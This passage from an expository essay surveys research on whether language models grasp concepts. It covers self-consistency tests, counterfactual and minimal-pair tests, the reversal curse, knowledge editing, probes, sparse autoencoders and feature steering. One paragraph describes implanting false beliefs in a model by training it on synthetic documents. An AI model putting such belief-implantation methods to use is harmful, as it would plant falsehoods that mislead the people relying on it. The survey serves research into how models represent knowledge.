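*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) extended this approach to ten newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and to 491 concepts. In each of its twelve tests, a model is asked to produce something with a certain property and then, in a new query, to evaluate the result. The paper calls agreement between the two steps generator-evaluator self-consistency. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that every original option is wrong, adds "None of the above" and then tries to answer the new question. In another, it gives an example of a concept and lists the example's attributes. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the six-yard line on a football pitch, listed several attributes and later denied that the line had all of them.

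Some tests are easier to pass by guessing than others. If C is the rate of agreement and p is the rate expected from guessing, the adjusted score is

(C − p) / (1 − p)

Suppose a model agrees with itself 80% of the time. On a yes-or-no test, p is 0.5 and the adjusted score is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. On a question with five options, p is 0.2 and the score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. On either test, guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. The earlier doubling for yes-or-no tests makes the same adjustment to the disagreement rate, so 20% disagreement becomes 0.4, which is 1 − 0.6.

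Averaged over the ten models, the adjusted scores ranged from −0.08 to 0.91. The highest was for noticing a false attribute that the model itself had included. The lowest, slightly worse than guessing, was for a test called Correct for Incomplete Reason, in which a model must give the right answer with an explanation that omits a key step, and then confirm that the explanation is incomplete. It can be hard to say whether something is missing. Mancoridis and Hitzig give the example of explaining that 11 is prime because neither 2 nor 3 divides it. There is no need to rule out 5 as well, because every composite number below 25 is divisible by 2 or 3, but they think the explanation is incomplete without that step. A model that called the explanation complete would have good reason to, but would still count as inconsistent.

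A tendency to say "yes" could also inflate the scores. In all four tests that involve explanations, "yes" counts as agreement, so a model that always said "yes" would score perfectly on them. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from self-consistency. Sahu, Cogswell and colleagues had a similar problem in *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency* (2022), where they tried to predict a model's answer to one question about, say, mountains from its answers to related questions. Some of the smaller models said "yes" to almost everything, so the researchers paired each question whose answer was "yes" with one whose answer was "no".

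### Consistency and clinical mistakes

A developer building a system that reviews its own work might reasonably choose the most self-consistent model available. Mancoridis and Hitzig checked whether such models are also more reliable in medicine. They used a collection of realistic clinical cases, each paired with a mistake that a language model had made and doctors had confirmed. For each model and medical concept, they calculated how often the model reproduced the confirmed mistakes (Y), its accuracy on medical exam questions (A) and its average adjusted self-consistency (C). They then fitted the equation

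E[Y] = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁A + β₂C)))

The estimate of β₂ was 1.116, which means models with higher self-consistency reproduced more of the mistakes, even after allowing for exam accuracy. If C increases by 0.2, the odds of reproducing a mistake rise by a factor of e^0.223, or about 1.25. With that change, a model that reproduced 30% of the mistakes would be expected to reproduce about 35%. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this the consistency dilemma, because self-consistency makes a model convenient for checking its own work but was associated with more mistakes.

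The association appears when different models are compared, but not when concepts are compared within a single model. When the researchers gave each model its own baseline, so that its concepts were compared only with one another, the coefficient fell from 1.116 to 0.147 (standard error 0.334). Knowing which medical concepts a model uses most consistently therefore did not help predict where it would go wrong. The study is also observational and includes only ten models, so some other difference between them could explain the association.

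One such difference may be how thorough the models are. Dropping the Correct for Incomplete Reason test from the average substantially weakened the association, while dropping any other single test made little difference. Mancoridis and Hitzig looked closely at triage, the task of deciding how urgently a patient needs care, and found that the models often gave roughly the right advice but left out safety warnings, follow-up steps or the signs that should send a patient to hospital. They think a model does something similar when it produces and then endorses incomplete reasoning in the test.

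The design of the test suggests a slightly different explanation, which nobody has tested. A model that habitually explains everything might include the step it was supposed to omit. It would then correctly judge that nothing was missing, and the test would count this as inconsistent. The same habit would make the model less likely to leave out a warning to a patient, so a thorough model would score lower on self-consistency and reproduce fewer mistakes. This would also explain why the association disappears within models, since the habit would affect all of a model's concepts.

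The dilemma does not imply that making a particular model more consistent would make it less reliable. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) proposes to align the answers a model generates with those it accepts as valid, on the intuition that this will improve accuracy. That could well work where the model checks answers better than it generates them, as GPT-4o did with rhymes.

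### Recognising a definition

Stating a correct definition is also different from recognising one. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or replacing some of the words. GPT-5.2, with its extended reasoning turned off, rejected 96.2% of the false definitions but also 83.7% of the correct ones. Its average accuracy across the two sets was about 56%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 74.6% of the correct definitions and rejected 63.0% of the false ones, for an average of about 69%. On a test with only false definitions, GPT-5.2 would have scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6.

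The prompt that Ejaz and colleagues quote has a place for the definition but none for the term it defines. If the models never received the term, many of their rejections are easier to excuse, because nobody can check a definition without knowing what it is supposed to define. Some of the wrong acceptances are understandable too. In one case, the researchers shortened a definition of standby redundancy by removing the requirement that the failure be in a primary element. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.2 accepted the shortened version and restored the missing detail in its explanation. The researchers treat this as an error, but knowledgeable people often read loosely worded definitions in the same charitable way.

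### Recognising without using

The gap is particularly wide in some tests of reasoning about other people's minds. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) used short stories about characters who lack important information, such as a shopper who doesn't know that the milk in a sealed carton has gone off. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, correctly identified the characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted what they would do only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two options, so guessing would have given 50%. A score this far below chance suggests a systematic error, such as predicting that the shopper will put the milk back because it is bad.

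Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised the second score to 63.2%. The reminder did not mention what the character would do, so the model still had to infer the action from the belief. It evidently could do so in many cases where it had failed without help. Even so, 63.2% is not far above guessing. Worked examples improved the model's predictions of behaviour but made it worse at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable. Saxena and colleagues tested only three fairly small models, and leave open whether leading models have the same gap.

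Similar failures occur in mathematics. According to the rational root theorem, if a fraction p/q in lowest terms is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, then p divides the constant term and q divides the leading coefficient. In *CORE*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o could state the theorem correctly but misjudged a problem in which the numerator and denominator had swapped roles. They also gave smaller models 1,110 quiz questions with the answer options in four different orders. Qwen2-Math-7B answered 74.3% of the original questions correctly, but only 45.9% correctly in all four orders.

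Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to shallow cues, but part of it comes from the stricter standard. If the model had an independent 74.3% chance of success each time, it would get all four right only about 31% of the time. It did so more often than that, so its answers were more stable than independent chances would produce. Still, the result shows that a single correct answer overstated what the model could do reliably.

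With grammar, the gap can be reversed. Hu and Frank found that models can do better when tested through their probabilities than through their direct answers. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports that this gap shrinks as models grow. For languages with the most training text, base models in Google's Gemma 3 family scored 47 percentage points higher on probabilities than on direct answers at the smallest size tested, and 7 points higher at the largest.

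### Errors that repeat

Consistency is least informative when a model makes the same mistake every time. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, studied documents that give familiar words special meanings. In one contract, "Trademarks" covers only the names in an attached list, and a later clause requires a distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks. GPT-5.6 Terra was asked whether the distributor had to report misuse of a name not on the list. It answered wrongly without the definition and correctly with it.

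One of the models they tested, GPT-6 Astra, is among OpenAI's most recent. It followed an unusual definition in 99.8% of cases when the prompt included it. On other questions, about an invented vocabulary, it did not see the definitions. There it was wrong 36.5% of the time about common words with new meanings, and 4.2% of the time about words with their usual meanings. (Wu and Xiao had a model draft the answers to these questions, and two other models agreed with 18 of the 20 answers they checked.)

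Wu and Xiao then checked whether the answers of another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, showed signs of error. They asked it each question once and then sampled ten more answers. Of its 229 initial errors, 93 recurred in all ten samples, and a majority vote still left 142 questions wrong. For redefined common words, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating its wrong answers from its right ones. Asking a second model would often not have helped either. On the questions both models answered, DeepSeek was wrong on 78% of those GPT-6 Astra got wrong, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent.

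In a further test, DeepSeek explained each term from its own general knowledge and then answered the question with that explanation in its context. Its accuracy rose only from 69.9% to 70.8%, whereas the definition from the source raised it to 96.6%. The explanations fixed 86 errors and introduced 79 new ones.

These errors show that a model can define a word, apply it and repeat its answer without contradicting itself, and still be wrong about what the word means in the document. The models may still have the concept TRADEMARK, since a lawyer who saw only the later clause of the contract might also misread "Trademarks".

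### A stable wrong concept

A model could pass every consistency test with a wrong concept, as long as it used that concept everywhere. Suppose a chat model's concept of arthritis also covered bursitis. It might define arthritis as painful inflammation in or around a joint, give an inflamed bursa as an example, and approve that example a week later. If f is the model's interpretation, it writes only examples for which f(x) = 1 and accepts an example exactly when f(x) = 1. The two steps always agree, however far f is from the correct interpretation f\*. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* allows for this by defining consistency as a match between a model's answers and checks and its own beliefs about which responses are valid, even if those beliefs are false.

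Inconsistency is more informative than consistency, but its importance depends on what it takes to have a concept. If the chat model applied ARTHRITIS to a case and then, with no new information, denied that it applied to the same case, an inferentialist would have reason to doubt that any one state of the model played the concept's role. On a referential account, the model could still be thinking about arthritis, as Burge's patient was, and one of its two answers would be false. On an ability-based account, repeated failures under fair conditions would be direct evidence that the model lacked the concept, but a failure to write an example with exactly four paragraphs and no adjectives would be very weak evidence.

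The model's answers should still agree, since a model that contradicts itself about a patient must be wrong at least once. But if the model counts bursitis as arthritis, asking it to check its diagnosis will not reveal the mistake. Somebody would have to give the model a case of bursitis and compare its answer with the diagnosis of a doctor who had examined the joint.

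## Counterfactual use as evidence

A model whose concept of arthritis also covers bursitis can be right about every ordinary case of arthritis. To expose the mistake, a tester has to change a case and see whether the model's answer changes when it should. Researchers call at least three kinds of such test "counterfactual", and each rules out a different explanation of a model's success.

Testers can ask the model to reason under a false supposition, for instance that a virus causes osteoarthritis. A model that draws the right conclusions is doing more than repeating stored facts, since those facts point to other conclusions. Testers can also use minimal pairs, which are cases that differ in one respect, like the sentences Hu and Frank used to test grammar. For example, they can change one detail in a patient's description so that the concept no longer applies. A model that classifies both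 versions correctly is not using a proxy concept that ignores this detail. Testers can also change only irrelevant features, such as the patient's name or the style of the notes. If the verdict stays the same, it does not depend on those features.

Testers have to use minimal pairs and irrelevant changes together. A model that answers "arthritis" to everything gives the same answer when the wording changes, and it also gets one case in every minimal pair right. If testers count a pair only when both answers are correct, that model scores 0% instead of 50%, and one that guesses scores about 25%.

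A model that relies on memorised associations should fail all three tests. Many texts contain the riddle about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, along with the answer that they weigh the same. If a tester changes the feathers to two kilograms, nearly every word still matches the riddle, so association favours the old answer. Millière and Buckner report that models able to solve advanced mathematical problems can still fail variations on this riddle. An irrelevant change removes familiar words without changing the right answer, so the model may wrongly change its answer. Under a false supposition, association favours what is actually true, which is now the wrong answer.

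### A small test set for ARTHRITIS

Four items are enough to show how the tests differ.

| Item | Text | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Typical case | A woman of 60 has had a swollen, painful knee for a year. It is stiff every morning. A scan shows that the joint is inflamed and the bursa is normal. | Arthritis |
| Minimal change | The same, except that the scan shows that the bursa is inflamed and the joint is normal. | Not arthritis |
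| Change of wording | For twelve months a sixty-year-old's knee has been puffy and sore, and it takes her a while to get it moving after a night's sleep. Imaging finds synovitis (inflammation of the joint lining) and a healthy bursa. | Arthritis |
| Supposition about the word | Suppose doctors had always used "arthritis" for inflamed bursae as well as inflamed joints. Would the woman with the inflamed bursa have had arthritis? | No, although doctors would have been right to say "She has arthritis" |

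The two scan reports contain the same words in a different order, so a model that only registers which words appear will give both women the same diagnosis.

If doctors had used the word "arthritis" more broadly, the sentence "She has arthritis" would have been true in their usage. But her knee would have been the same, with an inflamed bursa and a healthy joint, so she would not have had the disease that people actually call arthritis. People easily hear the question about the disease as a question about the word, so a tester should ask both questions explicitly.

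On inferential accounts, doctors who applied "arthritis" more broadly would have had a different concept, because they would have inferred that a patient with an inflamed bursa had "arthritis". The model has to use their inferences when describing what they would say, and its own when diagnosing the knee. If it mixes the two, it makes bad inferences with ARTHRITIS, which counts directly against its having the concept.

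On referential accounts, its actual history or structure determines what the model's concept refers to, and no supposition changes that, just as calling XYZ "water" would not turn it into H₂O. A model that gave the wrong answer could still be thinking about arthritis and saying something false about it, as Burge's patient did. The right answer is still useful to a referentialist, because if the model's internal state were only about how people use a word, one would expect its answer about the knee to change with the usage.

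### GPT-4 in unfamiliar conditions

The best-known experiments with false suppositions concern mathematics, games and logic. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built eleven pairs of tasks in which the method stays the same but the assumed conditions change. They treat a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w stands for the conditions. For addition, w is the number base:

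f_ten(35, 46) = 81

f_nine(35, 46) = 82

Base nine has no digit 9, so a column carries when it reaches nine. A model with a general method for addition should add about equally well in base nine and base ten.

A model could also fail because it had not understood the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore added easier questions that check comprehension, such as which number comes next in base nine, or where the bishops start on an altered chessboard. These are some of the results for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, when the prompt asked it to think step by step:

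| Task | Usual conditions | Altered conditions | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition (base nine) | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal (knights and bishops swapped) | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Logical deduction (premises that violate common sense) | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Placing three objects by compass directions (directions rotated by 180°) | 98% | 9% | 100% |

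Guessing would give 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 did hardly better than chance there although it knew where the pieces stood.

The results for addition are easier to explain by how common a base is in training text than by how difficult it is. GPT-4 scored 74% in base sixteen, even though that base needs six extra digits and is much further from base ten than base nine is. Programmers often use bases eight and sixteen, so both are common in training text, and all four models in the study generally did better in them than in bases nine and eleven. But GPT-4 was not simply reciting sums, because its accuracy in base nine rose to 88.4% when Wu and colleagues gave it sixteen worked examples. They conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

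The addition results are better evidence that GPT-4's procedure for adding depended on base-ten numerals than that it lacked the concept ADDITION. A number base is a way of writing numbers, and plenty of people who can add would make mistakes in base nine. The chess result is more worrying for an inferentialist, because whether a bishop can make a given first move follows directly from where it stands and how bishops move.

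### The reversal curse

Researchers can also teach a model new facts, rather than change the conditions in a prompt, and see which consequences it draws. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Thirty of the facts put the description first, and each appeared in 30 paraphrases. On questions such as who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. On reversed questions, such as who Uriah Hawthorne was, it was right 0.1% of the time. When trained on facts that put the name first and then prompted with the description, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

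Anyone who has the concept of identity can infer "B is A" from "A is B". Berglund and colleagues found that models can do this when the fact appears in the prompt, so their failure to reverse facts learned in training does not show that they lack the concept. The failure concerns what a model stores when it learns a sentence. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that ordinary training rewards a model for predicting B after A, but not directly for predicting A after B. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.

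Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. When asked for a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, it named the parent 79% of the time. When given a parent it had named, it identified the celebrity child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, and people who know the name of Tom Cruise's mother might not recognise it out of context either.

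In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversals. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied models trained with related remedies and found little evidence that they had a single representation of each fact. The models seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. If so, they give the answers that somebody who understood the identity would give, but they lack the single state that many inferentialists would expect to produce the answers in both directions.

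### Ripple effects of edited facts

Some methods change a fact directly in a model's weights. If an edit makes a model answer that Lionel Messi plays for a different team, the model should also change its answer about which league he plays in, but not about who his mother is. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the implied changes ripple effects. They tested thousands of edits, counting only successful ones and only follow-up questions whose underlying facts the model could already state. On average, the edited models answered between 38% and 66% of these questions correctly.

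The same models did better when the researchers left the weights unchanged and wrote the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". On LLaMA, an open model from Meta, this beat a leading editing method by 29 percentage points. LLaMA could evidently work out many of the fact's consequences when the fact was in the prompt, so its failures after editing were mostly due to the editing method.

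Work on removing knowledge from models supports this reading. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) define a "ripple effect" as unintended damage from this removal. For example, a model may get worse at questions about allergies after a developer removes its knowledge of viruses. They compared eight methods and found that the damage decreased as subjects got further from the target. Each method produced its own pattern of damage, which was nearly identical across four models.

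A newer approach trains a model on many synthetic documents that treat the false fact as true. According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), this works best when the documents state the fact directly and agree with one another about the imagined world. Attributing the documents to well-known people and institutions matters much less. The model therefore learns whatever the documents repeat, unlike a speaker who defers to experts.

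### Newer models

Models still did fairly poorly on counterfactual tasks in 2025. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) found that models given a false premise often ignored it and relied entirely on stored knowledge. Models had similar trouble with images. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested whether they could count the pieces in altered chess starting positions. Two models without extended reasoning were right less than 10% of the time. Three reasoning models did better, but the paper summarizes their results only by saying that each exceeded 26%.

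The best 2026 evidence on whether models rely on familiar content comes from a test that replaces it with invented content. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics, wrote twelve questions about each, and made ten versions with invented names, dates and numbers, keeping the reasoning that each question required the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, answered 95.7% of the original questions correctly and 92.3% of the invented ones. The drop in accuracy is small, but the model made 1.8 times as many errors. On reasoning questions whose answers did not change, only three of the nine models tested did significantly worse with the invented versions.

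When a model got an invented reasoning question wrong, it gave the famous answer to the original question only 1.0% to 3.2% of the time, depending on the model. Reciting that answer was therefore not the usual cause of errors. More reasoning did not help much. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, the gap between original and invented questions was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at high effort.

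Language models have more trouble with information that contradicts known facts than with information that is only unfamiliar. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) gave models football databases with altered facts, such as different capitals for countries, and told them to use only the tables. GPT-5.4-Mini, a small commercial model, read single values from the altered tables as accurately as from the true ones. Its accuracy was 10 points lower on the altered tables when it had to connect several tables, and 19 points lower when it also had to put events in order or compare them. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's accuracy on the hardest questions fell only from 94.6% to 89.2%, a difference of four questions out of 74. Wang and Liu did not tell either model to reason step by step.

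None of these studies repeats the tasks of Wu and colleagues, so their figures cannot be compared directly with GPT-4's. Still, Millière and Buckner report that language models are getting better at advanced competition problems that require step-by-step proofs, and it would be very surprising if models that can solve these could not add in base nine. Models also follow unusual conditions stated in the prompt much better than they used to. GPT-6 Astra, for example, almost always followed Wu and Xiao's unusual definitions when they were in its prompt.

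At least until late 2025, language models had difficulty with counterfactual questions that required working backwards from what actually happened. Suppose a program computes y = x + u, where u is hidden, and it gave 7 when x was 2. To say what it would have given if x had been 4, a model must first work out that u was 5, and then compute 9. If the prompt states that u is 5, the model can skip the first step. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) reports that reasoning models such as o4-mini were nearly perfect at predicting the effect of a change in code, but got less than half of the questions right when they also had to infer a hidden value. Diagnosis often requires this kind of inference, as when a doctor asks whether a patient's knee would have swollen without the fall.

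Results from open-ended questions are harder to interpret. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six models 220 questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.6 out of 100, and some answers reverted to describing the real world. However, another model graded the answers, and the study included no matching questions about the actual world, so the score may reflect how hard it is to write a complete causal explanation of anything.

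### Missing concept or hard problem

A dispute over letter puzzles shows how researchers can tell a missing concept from ordinary difficulty. In these puzzles, if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m". *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reported that GPT-3 did better overall on such puzzles than 57 university students. *Response* (2023) objected that GPT-3 might be reciting familiar sequences, and tested it with a shuffled alphabet beginning x, y, l, k, w. In that alphabet, "x y l k" becomes "x y l w". GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on versions of this test that also required longer steps through the alphabet.

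*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) proposed that the failures came from difficulty with counting. Finding the letter two places after another in a shuffled alphabet requires counting along the list. GPT-4 performed roughly as well as humans once it could write and run code, which it used only to convert letters into their positions. Counting is independent of seeing an analogy, so this explanation meets the condition that Millière and Rathkopf set for explaining away a failure. The critics were also partly right, since a model that has memorised the ordinary alphabet has less need to count when using it.

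Help of this kind must not solve the problem for the model. *CounterBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly answered every basic question about hypothetical changes when it followed a guided procedure. If the procedure specifies the steps, the result shows that the model can carry them out, but not that it would have found them itself.

*Response* used human scores to confirm that its altered puzzles were reasonable, not as a standard GPT-3 had to meet. Such scores also show which mistakes are compatible with having a concept. Many people accept the argument "All roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly", because the conclusion is believable. The argument is invalid, because the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. No one concludes that these people lack the concepts ALL and SOME. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which believable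 content swayed language models in much the same way, and in which the models were less confident on the problems that took people longer.

Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people who could think for as long as they needed would do about as well in unfamiliar conditions as in familiar ones. A fair comparison would give people and models the same instructions and enough time or written reasoning to follow them.

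Control tasks can separate the effect of conflicting claims from the effect of unfamiliar names. Tighidet and colleagues also replaced only some of the names and numbers in their documents. Accuracy fell until about half were invented, then partly recovered as the rest were replaced. If unfamiliar names were the only cause of errors, accuracy should have been lowest on the fully invented documents. Mixing real names with false claims about them evidently lowered accuracy too.

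The same method would work for ARTHRITIS. If a chat model makes mistakes when asked to imagine that arthritis affects only people under thirty, a tester could ask it to restate the supposition, then set the same problem about an invented disease. If the model succeeds with the invented disease, the steps were not too hard for it, and its stored information about arthritis is interfering with its reasoning. If it fails with both, the problem may simply be difficult, which the tester could check by giving it to medical students. Failure on the minimal pair is harder to excuse, because that test involves no strange supposition or long calculation. A model that diagnoses arthritis in a knee with a healthy joint is probably responding to the swelling and stiffness that usually accompany the disease.

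## Internal evidence: probes, features and interventions

A chat model that diagnoses arthritis in a swollen knee with a healthy joint may have processed the scan report wrongly, or it may have registered that the joint was healthy but given more weight to the swelling. The diagnosis is the same either way, so to find out which happened, researchers have to examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer.

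Researchers mainly use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Grammar is the clearest example, because nobody disputes the right answers. An English verb agrees with its subject, so a model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" should write "are", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. The model might do this by using an internal state that represents whether the subject is singular or plural.

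### Training a probe

Researchers begin by collecting sentences and labelling each subject as singular or plural. In some of the sentences, the subject must differ in number from the noun nearest the verb. Otherwise, a probe could score perfectly by detecting the number of that noun. Beckmann and Queloz describe the same difficulty with probes for what a text is about. A probe for politicians needs negative examples that mention other people and other political topics, or it may learn to detect people or politics in general.

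Next, researchers run the model on each sentence and record its activation at one layer, for instance at the last token before the verb. A linear probe turns this activation, x, into a probability that the subject is plural:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and b is a constant. To compute w · x, we multiply each number by its weight and add up the results. After adding b, σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. If x = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.5, 1, −2) and b = 0.5, the total is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. This gives a p of about 0.82, so the probe's output is "plural". Real activations contain thousands of numbers. Training the probe changes only w and b, not the model.

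The probe then has to classify new sentences, including some with a different structure. If all the training sentences began like "The keys to the cabinet", a probe might succeed by detecting whether the second word is singular or plural. A test sentence that begins "Near the cabinet, the keys that the guard lost" would expose this.

Even a good score on these tests may be due more to the probe than to the model. Harding (2023) explains in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that activations preserve most of the information in the input, so a powerful enough classifier could work out the subject's number for itself. To guard against this, researchers use control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. Researchers give each word an arbitrary label, the same wherever the word occurs, and train a probe of the same design to predict these labels. The probe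 can succeed only by memorising them, so if it does well, the design is too powerful and its success with the real labels is weak evidence about the model.

The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes training a probe as a way to estimate mutual information, the amount that an activation reveals about a property. If Z is the subject's number and X the activation, then

I(Z; X) = H(Z) − H(Z | X)

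H(Z) is the uncertainty about the subject's number before seeing the activation, and H(Z | X) is the uncertainty afterwards. When half the subjects are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit. The probe's average loss, measured in bits, can't be lower than H(Z | X) except by luck in the choice of test sentences. A loss of 0.2 bits therefore means that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the subject's number. Because this is a minimum, a probe that fails does not show that the information is missing.

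### From information to use

An activation may carry information that has no effect on what the model writes. Millière and Buckner report that naturalistic theories of representation have converged on two conditions. The information condition requires a state to carry information reliably about what it represents, and the use condition requires that information to guide the system's later processing and behaviour. A probe tests only the information condition. To test the use condition, researchers have to intervene by changing the activation and seeing what happens to the output.

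Harding sets out what such an intervention should do. It should make the property harder to read. If g(x) is a probe's output and a(x) is the altered activation, then

H(g(a(x))) > H(g(x))

so the probe is less certain than before. This should hold for every probe that is a plausible stand-in for the way later layers read the activation. The intervention should also leave probes for other properties, such as tense, with nearly the same readings. And the model's output should get worse in the way one would expect. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "The man with the children". If removing the information about number changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using it. If the model now gives 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", the intervention has disturbed the tense and left the number alone.

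One way to remove the information is to subtract the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction:

x′ = x − ((w · x) / (w · w)) w

Then w · x′ is zero, and the probe gives the same output for every sentence. Researchers train a new probe on the altered activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment in which Lasri and colleagues erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, which made the model worse at subject–verb agreement.

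Harding points out two weaknesses in the method. A more complicated probe can sometimes still recover the property, so later layers might recover it too. The subtraction can also damage information about other properties if their directions overlap with the one removed. Researchers can partly check for such damage by making random changes of the same kind and seeing whether they harm the output as much.

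### Tracing an error to its source

Suppose the model continues "The man with the children" with "wave at us". If a probe classifies the subject as plural, the model may have misrepresented its number. Researchers can shift the activation until the probe classifies the subject as singular, changing as little else as possible, and rerun the rest of the model. Different results would support different explanations of the error.

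| Probe's reading before correction | Verb after correction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Plural | "waves" | The state had the wrong value, and this caused the error |
| Plural | "wave" | The error had another cause, or the correction missed the form of the information that the model uses |
| Singular | No correction needed | The error arose in later processing |

The same test would help explain the misdiagnosed knee. If a probe reads "joint inflamed" although the scan report describes the joint as normal, and correcting the activation changes the diagnosis, the model had represented the report incorrectly. If the probe reads "joint normal", the mistake lies in how the model used that information.

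Millière and Buckner regard a successful correction as evidence of misrepresentation, but only once a theory has supplied a standard of correctness. The test assumes that the state is supposed to track whether the subject is singular or plural, which no probe can establish. For grammar, this assumption is easy to defend, because next-token prediction puts strong pressure on a model to track which noun is the subject. Under teleosemantics, this tracking would count as a function, but a state can have this function within language without being about anything outside the text.

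Philosophers disagree about how important the test is. Harding makes the possibility of misrepresentation one of three criteria for representation, because representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts nearly the same information condition but drops this criterion, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. The test is valuable to anyone who relies on a model's diagnoses, whichever side is right, because it helps to locate the fault when a diagnosis is wrong.

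### Features and how researchers find them

A probe can find only properties that researchers thought to look for. Other methods start from the activations and look for features, which are directions or components that respond to describable properties of the input.

Many researchers accept the linear representation hypothesis, according to which a model encodes features as directions in the space of possible activations. A layer with a few thousand neurons has only that many mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. Under the superposition hypothesis, models use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have neurons. Features stored this way interfere with each other. If two directions are 85° apart, an activation of strength 10 along one registers as 10 × cos 85°, or about 0.9, along the other. Models can still function despite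 this interference because most features are irrelevant to any given text.

To separate overlapping features, researchers train a second, smaller-purpose network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of directions:

x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here c is a constant list of numbers, each d is a direction the autoencoder has learned, and each f is how strongly that direction is active. The number of directions, n, is much larger than the number of neurons in the layer. Without a further restriction, the autoencoder could just copy the activation, so training penalises it unless nearly all the f values are at or near zero. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a given direction most strongly and try to identify what those texts have in common.

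### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The most famous feature is a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, that seemed to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found it and tested it in three ways.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" first tested the sensitivity of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature responded to the bridge's name, to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to text about it in several languages and to pictures of it. A feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would respond to these too, so the paper also tested specificity. The feature was strongly active only when the input mentioned or showed the bridge. Similar bridges and other sights in San Francisco activated it weakly at most.

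The remaining test was an intervention called steering. The researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and then prompted the model. Its replies kept returning to the bridge, whatever the subject. When asked about its physical form, the unaltered model answered that it was an AI and had none, while the steered model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its orange colour and suspension cables.

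Templeton and colleagues found millions of features in the same model, some of them abstract. They interpreted one, which responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, as a feature for transit infrastructure. In a later study, Tarng and colleagues found a feature for eyes that responded to the word in several languages, to the colon in the text face ":)" and to code that draws eyes.

### Understanding beside shortcuts

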